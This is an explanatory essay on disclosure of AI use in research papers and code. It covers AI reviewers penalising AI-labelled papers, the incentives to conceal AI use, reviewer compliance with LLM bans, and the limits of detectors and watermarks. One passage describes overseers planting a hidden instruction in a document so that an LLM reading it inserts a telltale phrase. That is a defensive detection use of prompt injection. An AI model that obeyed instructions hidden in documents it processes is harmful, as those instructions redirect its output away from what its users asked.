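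The next table gives the average change in rating for the other two statements, compared with no AI use. An asterisk marks a change that is significant after correcting for the number of tests.

| Reviewer | Agent, rating only | Agent, after a written review | AI author, rating only | AI author, after a written review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev (most likely rating) | −0.11* | – | −2.42* | – |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | −0.13 | −0.04 | −0.45* | −0.22* |
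| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | −0.19* | −0.13* | −0.37* | −0.27* |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | −0.14 | −0.03 | −4.12* | −0.51* |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −0.09 | +0.03 | −0.42* | −0.47* |
| Gemini 4 Argon | −0.48* | −0.32* | −0.52* | −0.43* |

Three of the six reviewers penalised the agent statement, and all six penalised the AI author statement. Most of the penalties were smaller when reviewers wrote a review first, especially Flash's. The AI author statement was the only statement of AI use in which nobody took responsibility for the content, which may explain part of its penalty. The agent statement was plainer than most real ones, which tend to present AI as "assisting" even with experiments.

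A drop of 0.1 or 0.5 points matters to authors only if it changes the decision. To estimate how often that happens, Leysen and colleagues simulated a conference in which a single AI reviewer ranks all the papers and the top 27.4% are accepted, the same rate as at ICLR 2026. They started with every paper reporting no AI use. Then, for one accepted paper at a time, they replaced the rating with one the paper received with the agent statement and checked whether it would still be accepted. Because a second review can lead to a rejection even when the statement stays the same, they also replaced the rating with a second one under no AI use and subtracted the rejections this caused.

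The three reviewers with a significant penalty rejected 8 to 18 percentage points more of the accepted papers when they saw the agent statement than when they re-reviewed without it. About 41 of the 150 papers were accepted, so the difference is roughly 3 to 7 papers. Sonnet had the largest increase, although its average penalty was less than half of Argon's. It changed its rating in only about 6% of repeat reviews, so even a few downgrades stood out.

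The effect of a penalty also depends on how finely the reviewer grades. Jev's probabilities can be averaged into an expected rating, which took 111 different values across the papers instead of at most six. On that scale, the agent statement lowered the rating by 0.44 points and raised the rejection rate among the accepted papers by 77 percentage points, because many of them were just above the cut-off. No review form uses such a rating, but a conference that averages several scores also ranks papers on a finer scale than any one reviewer uses, so it shouldn't assume that small penalties will be rounded away.

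The simulation covers the case in which one author discloses an agent and everyone else reports no AI. If all papers carried the same statement and lost the same number of points, the ranking would not change. The AI reviewers' scores differed from one another far more than any reviewer's scores shifted in response to the agent statement. When papers reported no AI use, Flash gave them an average of 8.08 and Haiku gave them 3.95. But a label penalty can change the ranking because it lowers the scores of particular papers, while a uniformly harsh reviewer lowers them all equally.

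Leysen and colleagues, who did not test people, knew of no study of whether an AI-use statement alone changes a human reviewer's rating of a paper. Akpinar and colleagues' study comes closest, but its experts read abstracts and were not deciding what to accept. Sharma and colleagues found lower ratings for weak LLM-assisted papers, but those papers differed in more than a label, so the ratings don't show whether a label alone has an effect.

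### Doubt without checking

A reviewer could defend the penalty for AI-labeled work as reasonable doubt. If experiments run by an AI contain more hidden faults, a paper that reports them deserves a lower rating than one that looks the same but reports experiments run by people, just as a group average deserves some weight when an individual score is unreliable. Studies that show reviewers identical work under different labels can't refute this defense, because the label is part of the reviewer's evidence.

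Leysen and colleagues reply that a reviewer with doubts should examine the evidence, code and data, whereas their AI reviewers lowered the rating without checking anything. The researchers ask whether a reviewer should also mark down a paper because a master's student collected the data. However, their reviewers received only the paper, with no code or data, and the LLMs ran at a low reasoning setting. Such a reviewer can do little about a doubt except lower the score or question the authors. The reply is more persuasive as advice to overseers, who can ask for the code.

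Checking papers for faults takes more work than penalizing them for an AI label, but it is more effective. Suppose that 100 otherwise acceptable papers report using an agent, and that 20 of them have a hidden fault. A label penalty that rejects 18 of the 100, whether or not they are faulty, removes about 4 faulty papers and 14 sound ones. A check that finds 60% of the faulty papers, with no false alarms, removes 12 faulty papers and no sound ones.

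Some of the evidence is also hard to explain as reasonable doubt about quality. Jev's expected rating fell by 0.73 points when the agent was called ChatGPT and by 0.32 when it was called Claude, a difference that would be reasonable only with some evidence about the two agents' research. Someone who has just read a story doesn't need the label to know whether they enjoyed it. In the consumer meta-analysis, the average effect was still −0.23 where the AI performed as well as the human. And doubt can't explain why a label would make misleading health posts more believable.

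The AI reviewers' overall pattern fits the defence better. They did not penalise help with prose, which any reader can judge, but some penalised having an agent run the experiments, which readers can't see. Nobody has shown that the size of the penalty matches the actual risk.

Whether a label makes people check more seems to depend on the setting. In *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026), an experiment on news articles, readers checked sources more often after both one-line and detailed disclosures of AI use, but their trust fell only after the detailed ones. The Microsoft engineers, by contrast, left no more comments on AI-labelled code than on the rest. The kernel maintainer who accepted Levin's patch thought he would have looked deeper if he had known its origin, but an overseer can't count on a label alone to prompt closer review. Telling reviewers to run particular tests or inspect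 particular files is more dependable.

### Hiding, delaying or showing the label

An overseer can require a statement of AI use without showing it to the people or systems that rate the work. The reasoning is the same as in double-blind review, which hides authors' names so that reputation can't influence the rating. Leysen and colleagues suggest that conferences consider this for AI reviewers, since software can easily remove the statement before the reviewer receives the paper. Removing it doesn't always hide AI use, however. A few papers in their experiment mentioned AI use elsewhere, and the reviewers detected the discrepancy.

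Reviewers who don't know an agent was involved lose a hint about where to look. To avoid this, a journal can have an editor read the disclosure statement and ask for the agent's logs or have someone rerun an experiment, while the reviewers rate the paper without knowing about the agent. A lone software maintainer can't separate the two jobs as easily.

The overseer can also reveal the statement after the reviewer has submitted a first rating. This leaves a record of what the reviewer thought of the work before knowing its origin, and still allows a second, more targeted look. But the reviewer may simply lower the rating. Nakano, Takezawa and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship*, had 261 people in Japan rate the writers of various texts, told them what share an AI had supposedly written, and asked them to rate the writers again. Trust,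 perceived competence and likability fell, and fell further as the stated share rose. Readers who knew more about AI were more tolerant.

No group in that experiment saw the label from the start, so the experiment doesn't show whether a late reveal does less damage than an early one. A late reveal can also make people question their own criteria for good writing, as it did in *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026) when writers learned that they had preferred an AI's text. The overseer should therefore keep both ratings and let the second replace the first only if the reviewer can point to something in the work that justifies the change.

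Showing the statement throughout is simplest, and it lets reviewers direct their attention from the first reading. It is the natural choice when acceptance certifies a person's skill. It also seems fairly safe for code review in teams like Microsoft's, where almost everyone uses AI. Fiction readers and engineers who avoid AI are much more likely to penalize work for AI use.

An overseer who shows statements should show one for every submission, including those that report no AI use. When only some items carry a warning, people tend to find the others more credible, according to earlier work reviewed in the face-evaluation paper. Most review queues mix AI-written and human-written work, and the paper also describes an experiment by Jakesch and colleagues in which attributing an Airbnb profile to AI lowered trust only when people believed they were seeing such a mix.

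For conference papers, the evidence so far supports hiding the statement from AI reviewers and revealing it to human reviewers after a first rating. A large conference could test this by showing the statement from the start to a random half of its reviewers and comparing how the two halves rate papers that report using an agent. It would need about 165 independent reviews in each half to have an 80% chance of detecting a penalty as large as the Chinese company's (d = −0.31), and nearly 1,600 in each to have the same chance of detecting a penalty of 0.1.

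## Disclosure rules and the incentive to conceal AI use

Submitters can avoid the label penalty by not mentioning AI. A disclosure rule forbids this, but it relies on submitters to report their own AI use. Some will do so regardless of the penalty, while others will weigh the penalty against the chance that the overseer finds out.

### The submitter's choice

Let L be the cost of disclosing AI use, p the chance that the overseer catches someone who conceals it, and S the sanction that follows. Concealment pays when

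L > p × S

This example assumes that a paper is sure to be accepted if it reports no AI use, and that acceptance is worth 1 to its author. Among the AI reviewers that penalised agents in Leysen and colleagues' simulation, disclosing an agent lowered the acceptance rate by 8 to 18 percentage points, so L is 0.08 to 0.18. If the author loses only that acceptance when caught, S is 1, and the author benefits from concealment unless p exceeds 8% to 18%. If the conference also rejects two of the author's other papers that it would have accepted, S is 3 and the threshold falls to about 3% to 6%.

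An author with a borderline paper has less to lose by concealing AI use, because a sanction makes no difference if reviewers would have rejected the paper anyway. Suppose disclosure would cut the author's chance of acceptance from 40% to 30%. Concealment then gives the author a better chance as long as p, the probability of detection, is below 25%.

This calculation leaves out conscience, fear of a public scandal and the possibility that someone discovers the concealment years later. It also assumes that authors know L and p, when they are actually guessing. The figures for L come from single AI reviewers, and human reviewers may react differently. Disclosure can also benefit authors. Mohapatra and Pruthi (2026), in *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research*, point out that an earlier disclosure statement can help authors defend themselves if a detector wrongly flags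 their paper for breaking the rules.

Loi (2026), in *The Journal of Prompt Engineered (Moral) Philosophy*, argues without presenting data that the pressure to under-report AI use is greatest for the most important work. The inequality supports this only under certain conditions. If L and S both consist of lost acceptances, a more valuable publication raises them equally and the threshold for p stays the same. But Loi also holds that AI help with developing an argument leaves no trace for a reviewer to find. If p is close to zero, only the author's reluctance to mislead people discourages concealment, and that reluctance probably doesn't grow as fast as the value of the publication.

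Employees face a similar choice. In *GPT Adoption and the Impact of Disclosure Policies*, Yang, Restrepo Amariles and colleagues (2025) had two analysts write research briefs for fictitious clients and then revise them with ChatGPT. Managers at a consulting firm evaluated the briefs, but only some were told how the analysts had produced them. Managers who weren't told had trouble recognising ChatGPT's part. Disclosure gave the others useful information, but they undervalued the contribution of analysts who had used ChatGPT, even though the revised briefs had taken more work in total.

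### Why silence doesn't expose concealment

A classic argument in economics implies that concealment shouldn't work for long. In 1981 Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom independently showed that sellers who can prove the quality of their goods will reveal it, even if no law requires them to. Suppose that five sellers have goods worth 10, 8, 6, 4 and 2. If all of them stay silent, buyers offer the average, 6. The seller with the best goods therefore proves their worth and gets 10. The average of the others is now 5, so the seller whose goods are worth 8 does the same. This process, which economists call unraveling, continues until only the worst seller is silent, and buyers can infer that the remaining goods are worth 2.

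Some economic models of disclosure assume that whatever a firm discloses is true, for example because an auditor has checked it, as Smith explains in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*. An author who used no AI has good news to disclose but usually can't prove it, and anyone can make the same claim.

Unraveling also fails when some people have nothing to disclose. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, argued that one reason company managers withhold information that would affect the share price is that investors can't be sure they have any. In *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers* (1988), investors who hear nothing can't tell whether the manager knows nothing or is hiding bad news, so only some managers disclose.

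Authors who used no agent are like the managers who know nothing, because their silence makes it harder to tell who is concealing something. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 40 of 100 papers used an agent and that reviewers deduct half a point from any paper they know used one. If nobody discloses, a suspicious reviewer should deduct 0.2 points from every paper (40% of 0.5), while an author who admits to using an agent loses the full 0.5. If 30 of the 40 disclose anyway, only 10 of the remaining 70 papers used an agent, and the deduction for silence falls to about 0.07. Each disclosure therefore makes silence look better, unlike among the five sellers, where it made silence look worse, and honest authors end up increasing the benefit of concealment.

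Staying silent about a practice gains an author little once nearly everyone does it. If 95 of the 100 papers used an agent, an author who said nothing would lose 0.475 points, almost as much as one who disclosed using an agent. AI use in general may already be this common in machine learning, since every ICLR 2027 statement that Leysen and colleagues classified reported some. Far fewer statements reported an agent, so an author who used one but mentions only help with grammar looks much like everyone else.

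Reviewers also have to be suspicious enough of silence. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) tested this in a laboratory game in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information, and many receivers trusted silence too much unless they got repeated feedback. Reviewers seldom learn whether a silent author used AI, so they have little opportunity to correct the same mistake.

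### A model of disclosure on content platforms

*When Is Self-Disclosure Optimal?* (Wu, Zhang and Mehra, January 2026) models what happens when a platform such as YouTube requires creators to label AI-generated content. Creators can make something themselves, use AI and say so, or use AI and hide it. Human work has a quality of 1. AI work costs less to make, and its quality, v, may be higher or lower than 1. If viewers know AI made something, they value it at only a fraction f of its quality, and f varies between creators because some audiences care more about authenticity.

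The platform's detector is right with probability β, which is more than half. If it catches a creator hiding AI use, viewers reduce their valuation by a further factor k and the platform imposes a fine. Before the platform takes its commission, AI work earns the following:

disclosed: f × v

concealed: (1 − β) × v + β × (k × f × v − fine)

The next table shows this calculation for one creator. Four of the values come from Wu and colleagues' illustrations: a detector that is right 60% of the time, k of 0.8, a 30% commission and a cost of 0.5 for human work. The rest are assumptions: AI work costs 0.1 to make and is as good as human work, but this creator's viewers value it at half its quality once they know its origin.

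| Creator's choice | Profit |
|---|---|
| No AI | 0.20 |
| AI, with no disclosure rule | 0.39 |
| AI disclosed under the rule | 0.25 |
| AI concealed under the rule, no fine | 0.35 |
| AI concealed under the rule, fine of 0.3 | 0.22 |

Without a fine, this creator conceals. The fine makes disclosure the better choice, but the creator still earns much less than before the rule existed. Wu and colleagues prove that total creator profit always falls. Creators who don't use AI earn the same as before. Viewers always discount the work of those who disclose, whereas before the rule they did so only if the detector caught the AI use. Those who conceal now also risk a fine and extra distrust.

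A disclosure rule can benefit the platform because the platform shares creators' revenue but not their costs. Some creators switch to AI to save money even though their viewers dislike it and revenue falls, and the rule discourages them. But the label also lowers the value viewers place on AI work they would otherwise have enjoyed, so the rule raises the platform's profit only when AI's quality and its cost savings are both moderate. The best fine for concealing AI use is high while AI work is weak, so that nobody conceals it, and drops to zero when AI work becomes very good.

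The disclosure rule always makes AI use more visible, but its effect on total quality depends on which kind of work it discourages. It can raise total quality when AI work is worse than human work and lower it when AI work is better. As models improve, a disclosure rule at a journal or software project could likewise go from raising quality to lowering it, which is a reason to review the rule regularly.

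The finding that creators lose is less likely to apply to a conference. In the model, human work is always worth 1, whatever happens to other creators' work, so creators who avoid AI gain nothing when their competitors have to label theirs. A conference has a limited number of places, so when an AI user loses one because of a label, another author gets it. The model also assumes that human creators whom the detector wrongly flags can clear their names at no cost, which makes enforcement look fairer than it would be.

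### How much AI use authors disclose

Few journal authors disclosed AI use in the first years of disclosure rules. He and Bu (2025), in *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge in AI-assisted Academic Writing*, found that about 70% of 5,114 journals had an AI policy in January 2025, and almost all of these policies required disclosure. They searched the methods and acknowledgements of 75,172 papers published since 2023 and found only 76 that disclosed using AI for writing. By their estimate, papers whose wording suggested AI use outnumbered papers that admitted to it by roughly 40 to 1 in the first quarter of 2025.

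Conferences and working papers have higher rates, although the samples and methods differ:

| Work | Share disclosing AI use |
|---|---|
| Journal papers, early 2023 | 0.01% |
| Journal papers, first quarter of 2025 | 0.43% |
| Papers accepted at EMNLP 2025, a language-technology conference | 40% |
| Submissions to ICLR 2026 | 64% |
| Economics working papers, July to October 2026 | about 20% |

The ratio of 40 to 1 doesn't mean that 39 of every 40 authors broke a rule. He and Bu estimated AI use for groups of papers from their word patterns and could not identify individual users or separate polishing from drafting. Some publishers don't require authors to disclose "light editing". A critic quoted by Bradford wants them to drop this exemption because it has no clear boundary. The journals' policies may also have been too recent to affect many papers.

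The estimated amount of AI text nevertheless grew as fast in journals with a policy as in those without one. About two thirds of the 76 disclosures came from journals with a policy, which is close to the share of journals that had one. This gives little reason to think the policies made authors more open, though the papers searched may not have been spread evenly across the journals.

Times Higher Education's *Fear of stigma blamed as 0.1 per cent of papers declare AI* (2026) reported stigma as the likely reason so few papers disclose AI use. He and Bu suggest that authors may fear bias, but they didn't ask any authors. People can also fail to disclose without meaning to hide anything. Mohapatra and Pruthi cite a survey of 777 researchers in which some hadn't disclosed their AI use because they considered it appropriate or normal. In *What Influences Readers' and Writers' Perceived Necessity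 of AI Disclosure?* (2026), an experiment with 727 people, readers thought disclosure more necessary than writers did.

Besides the vagueness of words such as "substantial", Loi describes several reasons a basically honest author may under-report AI use. An author who explored an argument with an AI and later rewrote every sentence may think of the AI's part as scaffolding that is no longer there. Authors also compare themselves with someone who accepts whatever the chatbot writes, and conclude that their own use was minor. A phrase such as "AI tools were consulted during drafting" also satisfies the rule while giving the reader almost no information.

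A high disclosure rate can hide the same problem. Mohapatra and Pruthi found 12,577 disclosure statements among 19,525 submissions to ICLR 2026, and 96.5% of the statements mentioned editing. They also asked 109 computer scientists to rate how necessary it was to disclose each kind of help, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (always).

| AI's task | How necessary to disclose | Share of ICLR statements that mention it |
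|---|---|---|
| Generating synthetic data | 4.02 | 2.1% |
| Creating or editing code | 2.96 | 16.1% |
| Editing for readability | below 2.5 | 96.5% |

Editing may have been the most common use, or authors may have admitted to editing and left out the rest to avoid a penalty. The statements are consistent with both explanations. One statement appeared word for word in 95 submissions, and shared authors don't explain the repetition. According to this statement, the LLM helped only with language and had no part in the ideas, methods or experimental design. Some of those 95 teams may have been telling the truth, but readers have no reason to think the teams wrote the statement with their own paper in mind.

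Economists disclose less often but tend to report more substantial help. Fourie (2026), in *AI and the research assistant*, found that about four in five of the disclosures he could classify included tasks such as coding, data work or analysis. Only one in eight papers that a detector flagged for AI-like prose disclosed any AI use. This is weak evidence of how much economists conceal, because some of the other flagged papers may have been false positives and a prose detector can't identify help with code.

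### An experiment with reviewers' own AI use

Reviewers have also had to follow rules on AI, and ICML 2026 tested two such policies in a randomised experiment. One banned any use of LLMs in reviewing. The other let reviewers use an LLM to understand a paper and related work or to polish their own text, but not to judge the paper or draft the review.

Authors could insist on the ban, and did so for 29.4% of main-track papers. Kim and colleagues randomly moved 1,686 of the 16,877 papers whose authors allowed either policy to reviewers working under the ban. The conference accepted 27.0% of the moved papers and 26.5% of the others, with average scores of 3.31 and 3.32 out of 6, respectively. Given the sample sizes, the true difference in acceptance rates is probably between about −1.7 and +2.7 percentage points. Scores were also almost identical in a second comparison, which used 940 papers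 that each had reviewers randomly assigned to both policies.

Some reviewers under each policy broke its rules. In an anonymous survey afterwards, 165 of 732 reviewers under the ban (22.5%) admitted using an LLM. Under the permissive policy, 155 of 425 (36.5%) admitted at least one forbidden use, such as asking for feedback points (24.2%), drafting parts of the review (16.2%) or identifying the paper's strengths and weaknesses (14.8%). Those who acknowledged questionable use often mentioned their workload or said they weren't sure what was allowed.

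The true rates may be higher, because people under-report misconduct even in anonymous surveys and because Kim and colleagues excluded reviewers whom the conference had already caught. Reviewers with awards for good work were over-represented, but adjusting for this hardly changed the figures. The two rates measure different behaviour, and many reviewers had chosen their own policy, so the rates don't show that the permissive policy was harder to obey.

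The ban still seems to have restrained many people. Under the permissive policy, 91.5% of the reviewers surveyed used an LLM, while 22.5% admitted using one under the ban. Self-selection explains some of this gap, since people who dislike LLMs were more likely to choose the ban. But a detector also classified more reviews as human-written among reviewers randomly assigned to the ban (48% against 35%), and 61.7% of the non-users who explained their choice mentioned following the policy. An imperfectly enforced rule can therefore change behaviour, but it can also give an advantage to those who ignore it, since three quarters of the reviewers who used LLMs said they saved time.

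The experiment provides much less evidence about rules on the origin of papers. In both groups of papers, authors used AI as they pleased, so the similar acceptance rates don't show that AI-assisted papers are as good as others or that reviewers treat them equally. Nor do they show that the two policies led to equally accurate decisions, because two sets of reviewers can accept the same share of papers but choose different ones. The evidence on compliance is more relevant, because if reviewers break a rule to save a few hours, even though many of them chose that rule, authors with a publication at stake may well do the same.

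### Reducing the incentive to conceal

An overseer who keeps the statement from reviewers removes much of L. Mohapatra and Pruthi suggest hiding statements about language help during review, because an author who reports using AI for translation reveals that English is probably not their first language. For the tasks that matter most, such as proposing hypotheses, they want a field in the submission form that reviewers and area chairs (the senior reviewers who oversee them) can use. Hiding only the language statements would protect authors from bias about language but do little to reduce concealment, because the penalties that Leysen and colleagues found were for using AI to do the research, not for writing help. To reduce concealment, the conference would also have to hide disclosures about research tasks from reviewers. Part of L would remain even then, because readers and hiring committees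 see the statement once the paper is published.

A promise that honest disclosure will not count against anyone is easier to make, but it binds only the overseer who makes it, and a reviewer can still quietly take off half a point. Kim and colleagues propose a form on which reviewers could report a wider range of LLM uses without stigma, such as getting help checking a particular theorem. The form would make such uses look normal, which may reassure people more than a promise does.

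Under a scrutiny rule, disclosing AI use can disadvantage contributors, because closer checking takes more time and finds more faults. In the earlier example, ordinary review rejected half of the defective submissions and closer checking rejected three quarters. A contributor with a sound patch loses only time by disclosing, while one with a defective patch also loses 25 percentage points of acceptance probability. Contributors may not know which kind they have, but those who never read the AI's code have good reason to suspect defects. The people whose work most needs checking therefore gain the most from hiding its origin. The project can reduce this advantage by checking some undisclosed submissions just as closely. If it checks a random fifth of them, the advantage falls from 25 points to 20.

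The overseer can also punish only false statements about AI use, not AI use itself. This requires questions with clear answers. In the template that Mohapatra and Pruthi recommend, authors list the important tasks for which they did and did not use AI, say how they checked the results, and take responsibility for them. When authors have to state whether they used AI for each task, they can no longer stay silent or answer vaguely, and answering "no" when they did use it is clearly a false statement.

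However, punishing false statements does not lower L. If L is 0.18 and the overseer catches 2% of concealers, the sanction would have to equal the loss of at least nine acceptances (0.18 divided by 0.02) to remove the incentive to conceal. Few overseers could justify that unless they were almost certain of guilt. A much smaller sanction would be enough if they also hid the statement from reviewers. If that cut L to 0.02, the sanction would only have to equal the loss of one acceptance.

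In May 2026, the preprint archive arXiv introduced a one-year ban for scientists whose papers contain hallucinated references or other obviously AI-generated content, according to Semafor's *AI-generated papers flood submissions to scientific journals* (2026). The ban gives authors a strong reason to check what an AI wrote but no reason to disclose that they used one, since an author who hides the AI's part and checks every reference is unlikely to be banned.

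Some open-source projects may prefer not to ask contributors whether they used AI. AI Contribution Policies' *Human Responsible* (2026), a template that any project can copy, forbids notes about AI tools. Contributors may use any tools they like on their own machines, but they must test their changes, understand every part and answer reviewers in their own words. On its own, the ban on notes would remove the incentive to conceal AI use, because contributors would have nothing to disclose.

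But the template also requires contributors to affirm that they wrote the submission themselves. Maintainers may close anything they suspect of being AI-generated, without proof, and may automatically close a submission that discloses AI use. If they always close disclosed submissions, contributors who disclose AI use lose any chance of acceptance, as do those who are found out. L and S are then both 1, and contributors do better by concealing AI use unless maintainers are certain to notice. The rule becomes an origin ban that punishes contributors for admitting to AI use. A merit rule like ClickHouse's avoids this, because admitting to AI use doesn't hurt a contributor's chance of acceptance. But the project gives up most of what it could have learned about where to look for faults.

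## Detecting undisclosed AI use

An author who conceals AI use is betting that the overseer is unlikely to find out. Detection makes discovery more likely, but it also creates a risk that the overseer will punish someone who followed the rules.

Most people can't detect AI text by reading it. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (Dibia, 2026) cites six experiments in which 4,600 participants judged whether people's descriptions of themselves came from an AI. They were right 50–52% of the time, which is close to chance. People who write with LLMs every day do much better, at least with non-fiction, but an overseer needs better grounds than a practised reader's impression to reject work.

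### What each kind of evidence can prove

A text classifier estimates from the wording alone how likely it is that an AI wrote a passage. Its developers train it on many human and AI texts to tell them apart. Other detectors skip this training and measure how predictable the words are to a language model, since LLMs tend to choose likely words. Both methods produce a score, and the overseer chooses the threshold above which a text counts as AI-generated. A higher threshold wrongly flags fewer people but misses more AI text. A high score is evidence that the text resembles AI output, but it can't show whose ideas the text contains or whether a person checked them.

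AI detectors differ widely in accuracy. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) tested four detectors on 1,992 passages, from news stories to résumés. Pangram, a commercial detector, made almost no errors on passages of medium length or longer, while an open-source detector based on the RoBERTa model wrongly flagged about 30–78% of human text. Jabarian and Imas suggest that an institution first decide what false positive rate it can accept, then compare how much AI text each detector finds within that limit. With a limit of 0.5%, only Pangram still worked well. In August 2026, the research group Epoch AI found that Pangram and two other commercial detectors did well on AI text from plain prompts but missed 10–18% of passages in which an AI had imitated a style.

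A watermark is a pattern that an LLM's developer builds into the model's output. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) explains the method with a sentence about the weather, which the model could continue with "overcast" or "grey". Normally a random number determines the choice, but with the watermark, a secret key and the few preceding words determine it. Readers don't notice the pattern, but anyone with the key can check a long series of word choices for it.

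A detected watermark means Claude was probably involved at some point, but it doesn't show whether Claude wrote the text or heavily edited it. This matters under a rule that allows editing. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) reported that proofreading alone could trigger the mark. Two days later, Anthropic explained that light proofreading may change too few words to register. A translation, by contrast, carries the mark throughout because Claude chooses every word. An author who writes a paper in Korean and has Claude translate it therefore produces the same evidence as one who has Claude write it.

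Failing to detect a watermark is weak evidence that no AI was used. Another company's LLM uses a different key, short passages contain too few word choices for reliable detection, and code has few places where two words would work equally well. Access to detectors is also limited. Anthropic now marks the text of nearly all its current models to comply with EU law, but its *How Claude marks AI-generated content* describes the text detector as a private preview for eligible organisations. The examples given of such organisations include regulators, news media and educational organisations, but not journals or software projects.

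An overseer can also detect AI use by hiding an instruction in a document, where a person won't normally see it but an LLM will read it. The instruction tells the LLM to include a particular phrase in its answer. If the phrase turns up, an LLM has almost certainly processed the document. This can catch a reviewer who receives a paper from a conference or a student who receives an assignment, but it's of little use against authors, who don't start from a document that the overseer prepared.

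A version history, the record of a document's successive drafts, can show that an author had worked out the argument before an AI edited the prose. It can therefore clear an innocent person, which a classifier score can't do. However, it records when words entered the document, not where they came from, and an author who kept no drafts has no such evidence.

### How often a flag is wrong

The false positive rate is the share of rule-abiding work that a detector wrongly flags. An overseer looking at a flagged paper needs to know the share of flags that are wrong, which also depends on how many submitters broke the rule.

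Suppose 300 of 1,000 submitted papers are in breach and a detector correctly flags 90% of those 300, or 270 papers. With a false positive rate of 0.1%, it also flags about 1 of the other 700, so about 1 flag in 271 is wrong. The next table shows this case and three others, all with invented inputs.

| Papers in breach | False positive rate | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Share of flags that are wrong |
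|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0.1% | 270 | 1 | 0.3% |
| 300 | 2% | 270 | 14 | 5% |
| 20 | 0.1% | 18 | 1 | 5% |
| 20 | 2% | 18 | 20 | 52% |

The second and fourth rows describe the same detector. When nearly a third of authors at a conference break the rule, 14 of the detector's 284 flags are wrong. About half of its flags are wrong when only 2% of authors break the rule, so an overseer who rejected every flagged paper would be no more accurate than if they tossed a coin for each one.

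The overseer doesn't know in advance how many papers are in breach but can estimate it from the number of flags. If b is the share in breach, t the share of breaches that the detector finds and f the false positive rate, then

share flagged = b × t + (1 − b) × f

b = (share flagged − f) ÷ (t − f)

If 284 of 1,000 papers are flagged, the estimated base rate b is (0.284 − 0.02) ÷ (0.90 − 0.02), or 30%. If 38 are flagged, b is about 2%, so the overseer should not act on the flags alone. The estimate depends on accurate values for the true positive rate t and the false positive rate f, and when few papers are flagged, a small error in f changes it a great deal.

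In October 2026, after an accusation that an LLM had written the story that won the Caine Prize for African writing, Emily Bender's *Pangram is not an oracle* (2026) examined what a detector's overall accuracy means for a single text. An accuracy figure describes how the detector performed on a collection of test texts. To apply it to one story, a reader has to assume that the story resembles the human texts in that collection and have some idea of how many comparable stories an AI wrote.

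### Permitted polishing and forbidden generation

Many conferences let reviewers use an LLM to polish a review but not to write one. In *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable*, Saha, Juneja and colleagues (2026) tested whether such a rule could be enforced, using 50,156 reviews with known origins. They started with 3,499 reviews from 2013 to 2017, which predate ChatGPT, then had LLMs polish these reviews, expand their main points into new ones, or write reviews from the papers alone. The table shows the share that two commercial detectors labelled as AI-generated. Its LLM reviews come from the harder part of the test, which used more models and more varied prompts.

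| How the review came about | Pangram | GPTZero |
|---|---|---|
| A person wrote it | 0.0% | 1.0% |
| A person wrote it and an LLM polished it | 3.1% | 3.4% |
| An LLM expanded a person's main points | 92.6% | 89.4% |
| An LLM wrote it from detailed instructions | 99.3% | 95.8% |
| An LLM wrote it from the paper and the reviewing guidelines | 97.0% | 96.0% |

The detectors separate the extremes very well, but the errors in the second row matter because the rule allows polishing. Both detectors can also answer "mixed", and the researchers counted only the reviews labelled fully AI-generated, so the 3% error rate leaves out polished reviews labelled "mixed". The rate also depended on which LLM did the polishing. For Pangram, it ranged from 0.5% with GPT-5 to 5.5% with a Qwen model.

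Polishing and generation are hard to tell apart because an LLM chooses many of the words in both cases. The rule depends on who formed the judgments, but a classifier can examine only the words. The third row shows the opposite problem. Pangram seldom called those reviews mixed, even though they contain a person's assessment of the paper, which the LLM expanded to about four times its original length. Saha and colleagues therefore doubt Pangram's widely reported claim that AI fully generated 21% of the reviews at ICLR 2026. Some of those reviewers probably supplied the content themselves.

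A reviewer can also break the rules by accident. When Saha and colleagues attached the paper to the request, omitted an explicit instruction to preserve the content, or set a generous word limit, the LLMs sometimes added new criticisms to the review they were asked to polish. Pangram labelled about 20% of reviews polished with such careless prompts as AI-generated. Some of those labels are arguably correct, even though the reviewer meant to comply. The researchers excluded these reviews from the 3% figure and checked by hand that the errors it counts were genuine.

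A detector's false positive rate also depends on which uses of AI the rules allow. In *Twice-Told Critiques*, Gusev (2026) used a detector called MELD at a threshold that flagged at most 0.4% of pre-2023 reviews in any of his sources. At the same threshold, it flagged 39.5% of human reviews that an LLM had polished. Those flags would be correct under a complete ban on LLMs, but they would be false positives if the rules allowed polishing, and the false positive rate could approach 40% if every honest reviewer polished. An overseer should therefore ask for the false positive rate on work that its own rules permit, a figure vendors rarely advertise.

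NeurIPS had more than 75,000 reviews in 2025. Saha and colleagues point out that a 3% error rate could therefore mean 2,250 wrongful accusations. This is an upper limit, since it assumes that every reviewer followed the rule and polished with an LLM. If only a third did, there would be 750. Under a blanket ban, by contrast, most reviewers who broke it only by polishing would go unnoticed, since Pangram classified 74.7% of the polished reviews as human.

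The conclusion in the paper's title that polishing-only rules are "not enforceable" is right if enforcement means punishing people based on a detector's result, but too strong if it means that an overseer can learn nothing. Suppose that, among 1,000 reviews, LLMs generated 200 and polished another 400. Pangram would flag nearly all of the 200 and about 12 of the 400, so roughly 94% of its flags would be right. That accuracy strongly justifies examining the flagged reviews, but not punishing everyone who wrote them without checking.

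### The NeurIPS position papers

The largest known rejection of papers for AI writing was at NeurIPS in 2026, in a track for position papers, which argue for a view instead of reporting new results. *AI-Generated Papers in the NeurIPS 2026 Position Paper Track*, a blog post by NeurIPS (2026), describes the decision. Authors could use AI in their research, but people had to write the substance of the final paper, with AI used only for "copy-editing or similar peripheral changes to the main text". Authors also had to state how they had used AI and attest that they had followed the rule.

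The track's chairs gave several reasons. They thought the research community gains little from AI-written argument, which is often slick but can drift from what the authors meant. Reviewers then have to do checking that the authors should have done. Even if the text is sound, it is unclear who deserves credit for it. The chairs accepted that an author could use AI responsibly and verify every line, but readers would have no way to know this. The chairs were unwilling to rely on declarations because so many submissions seemed to break the rule.

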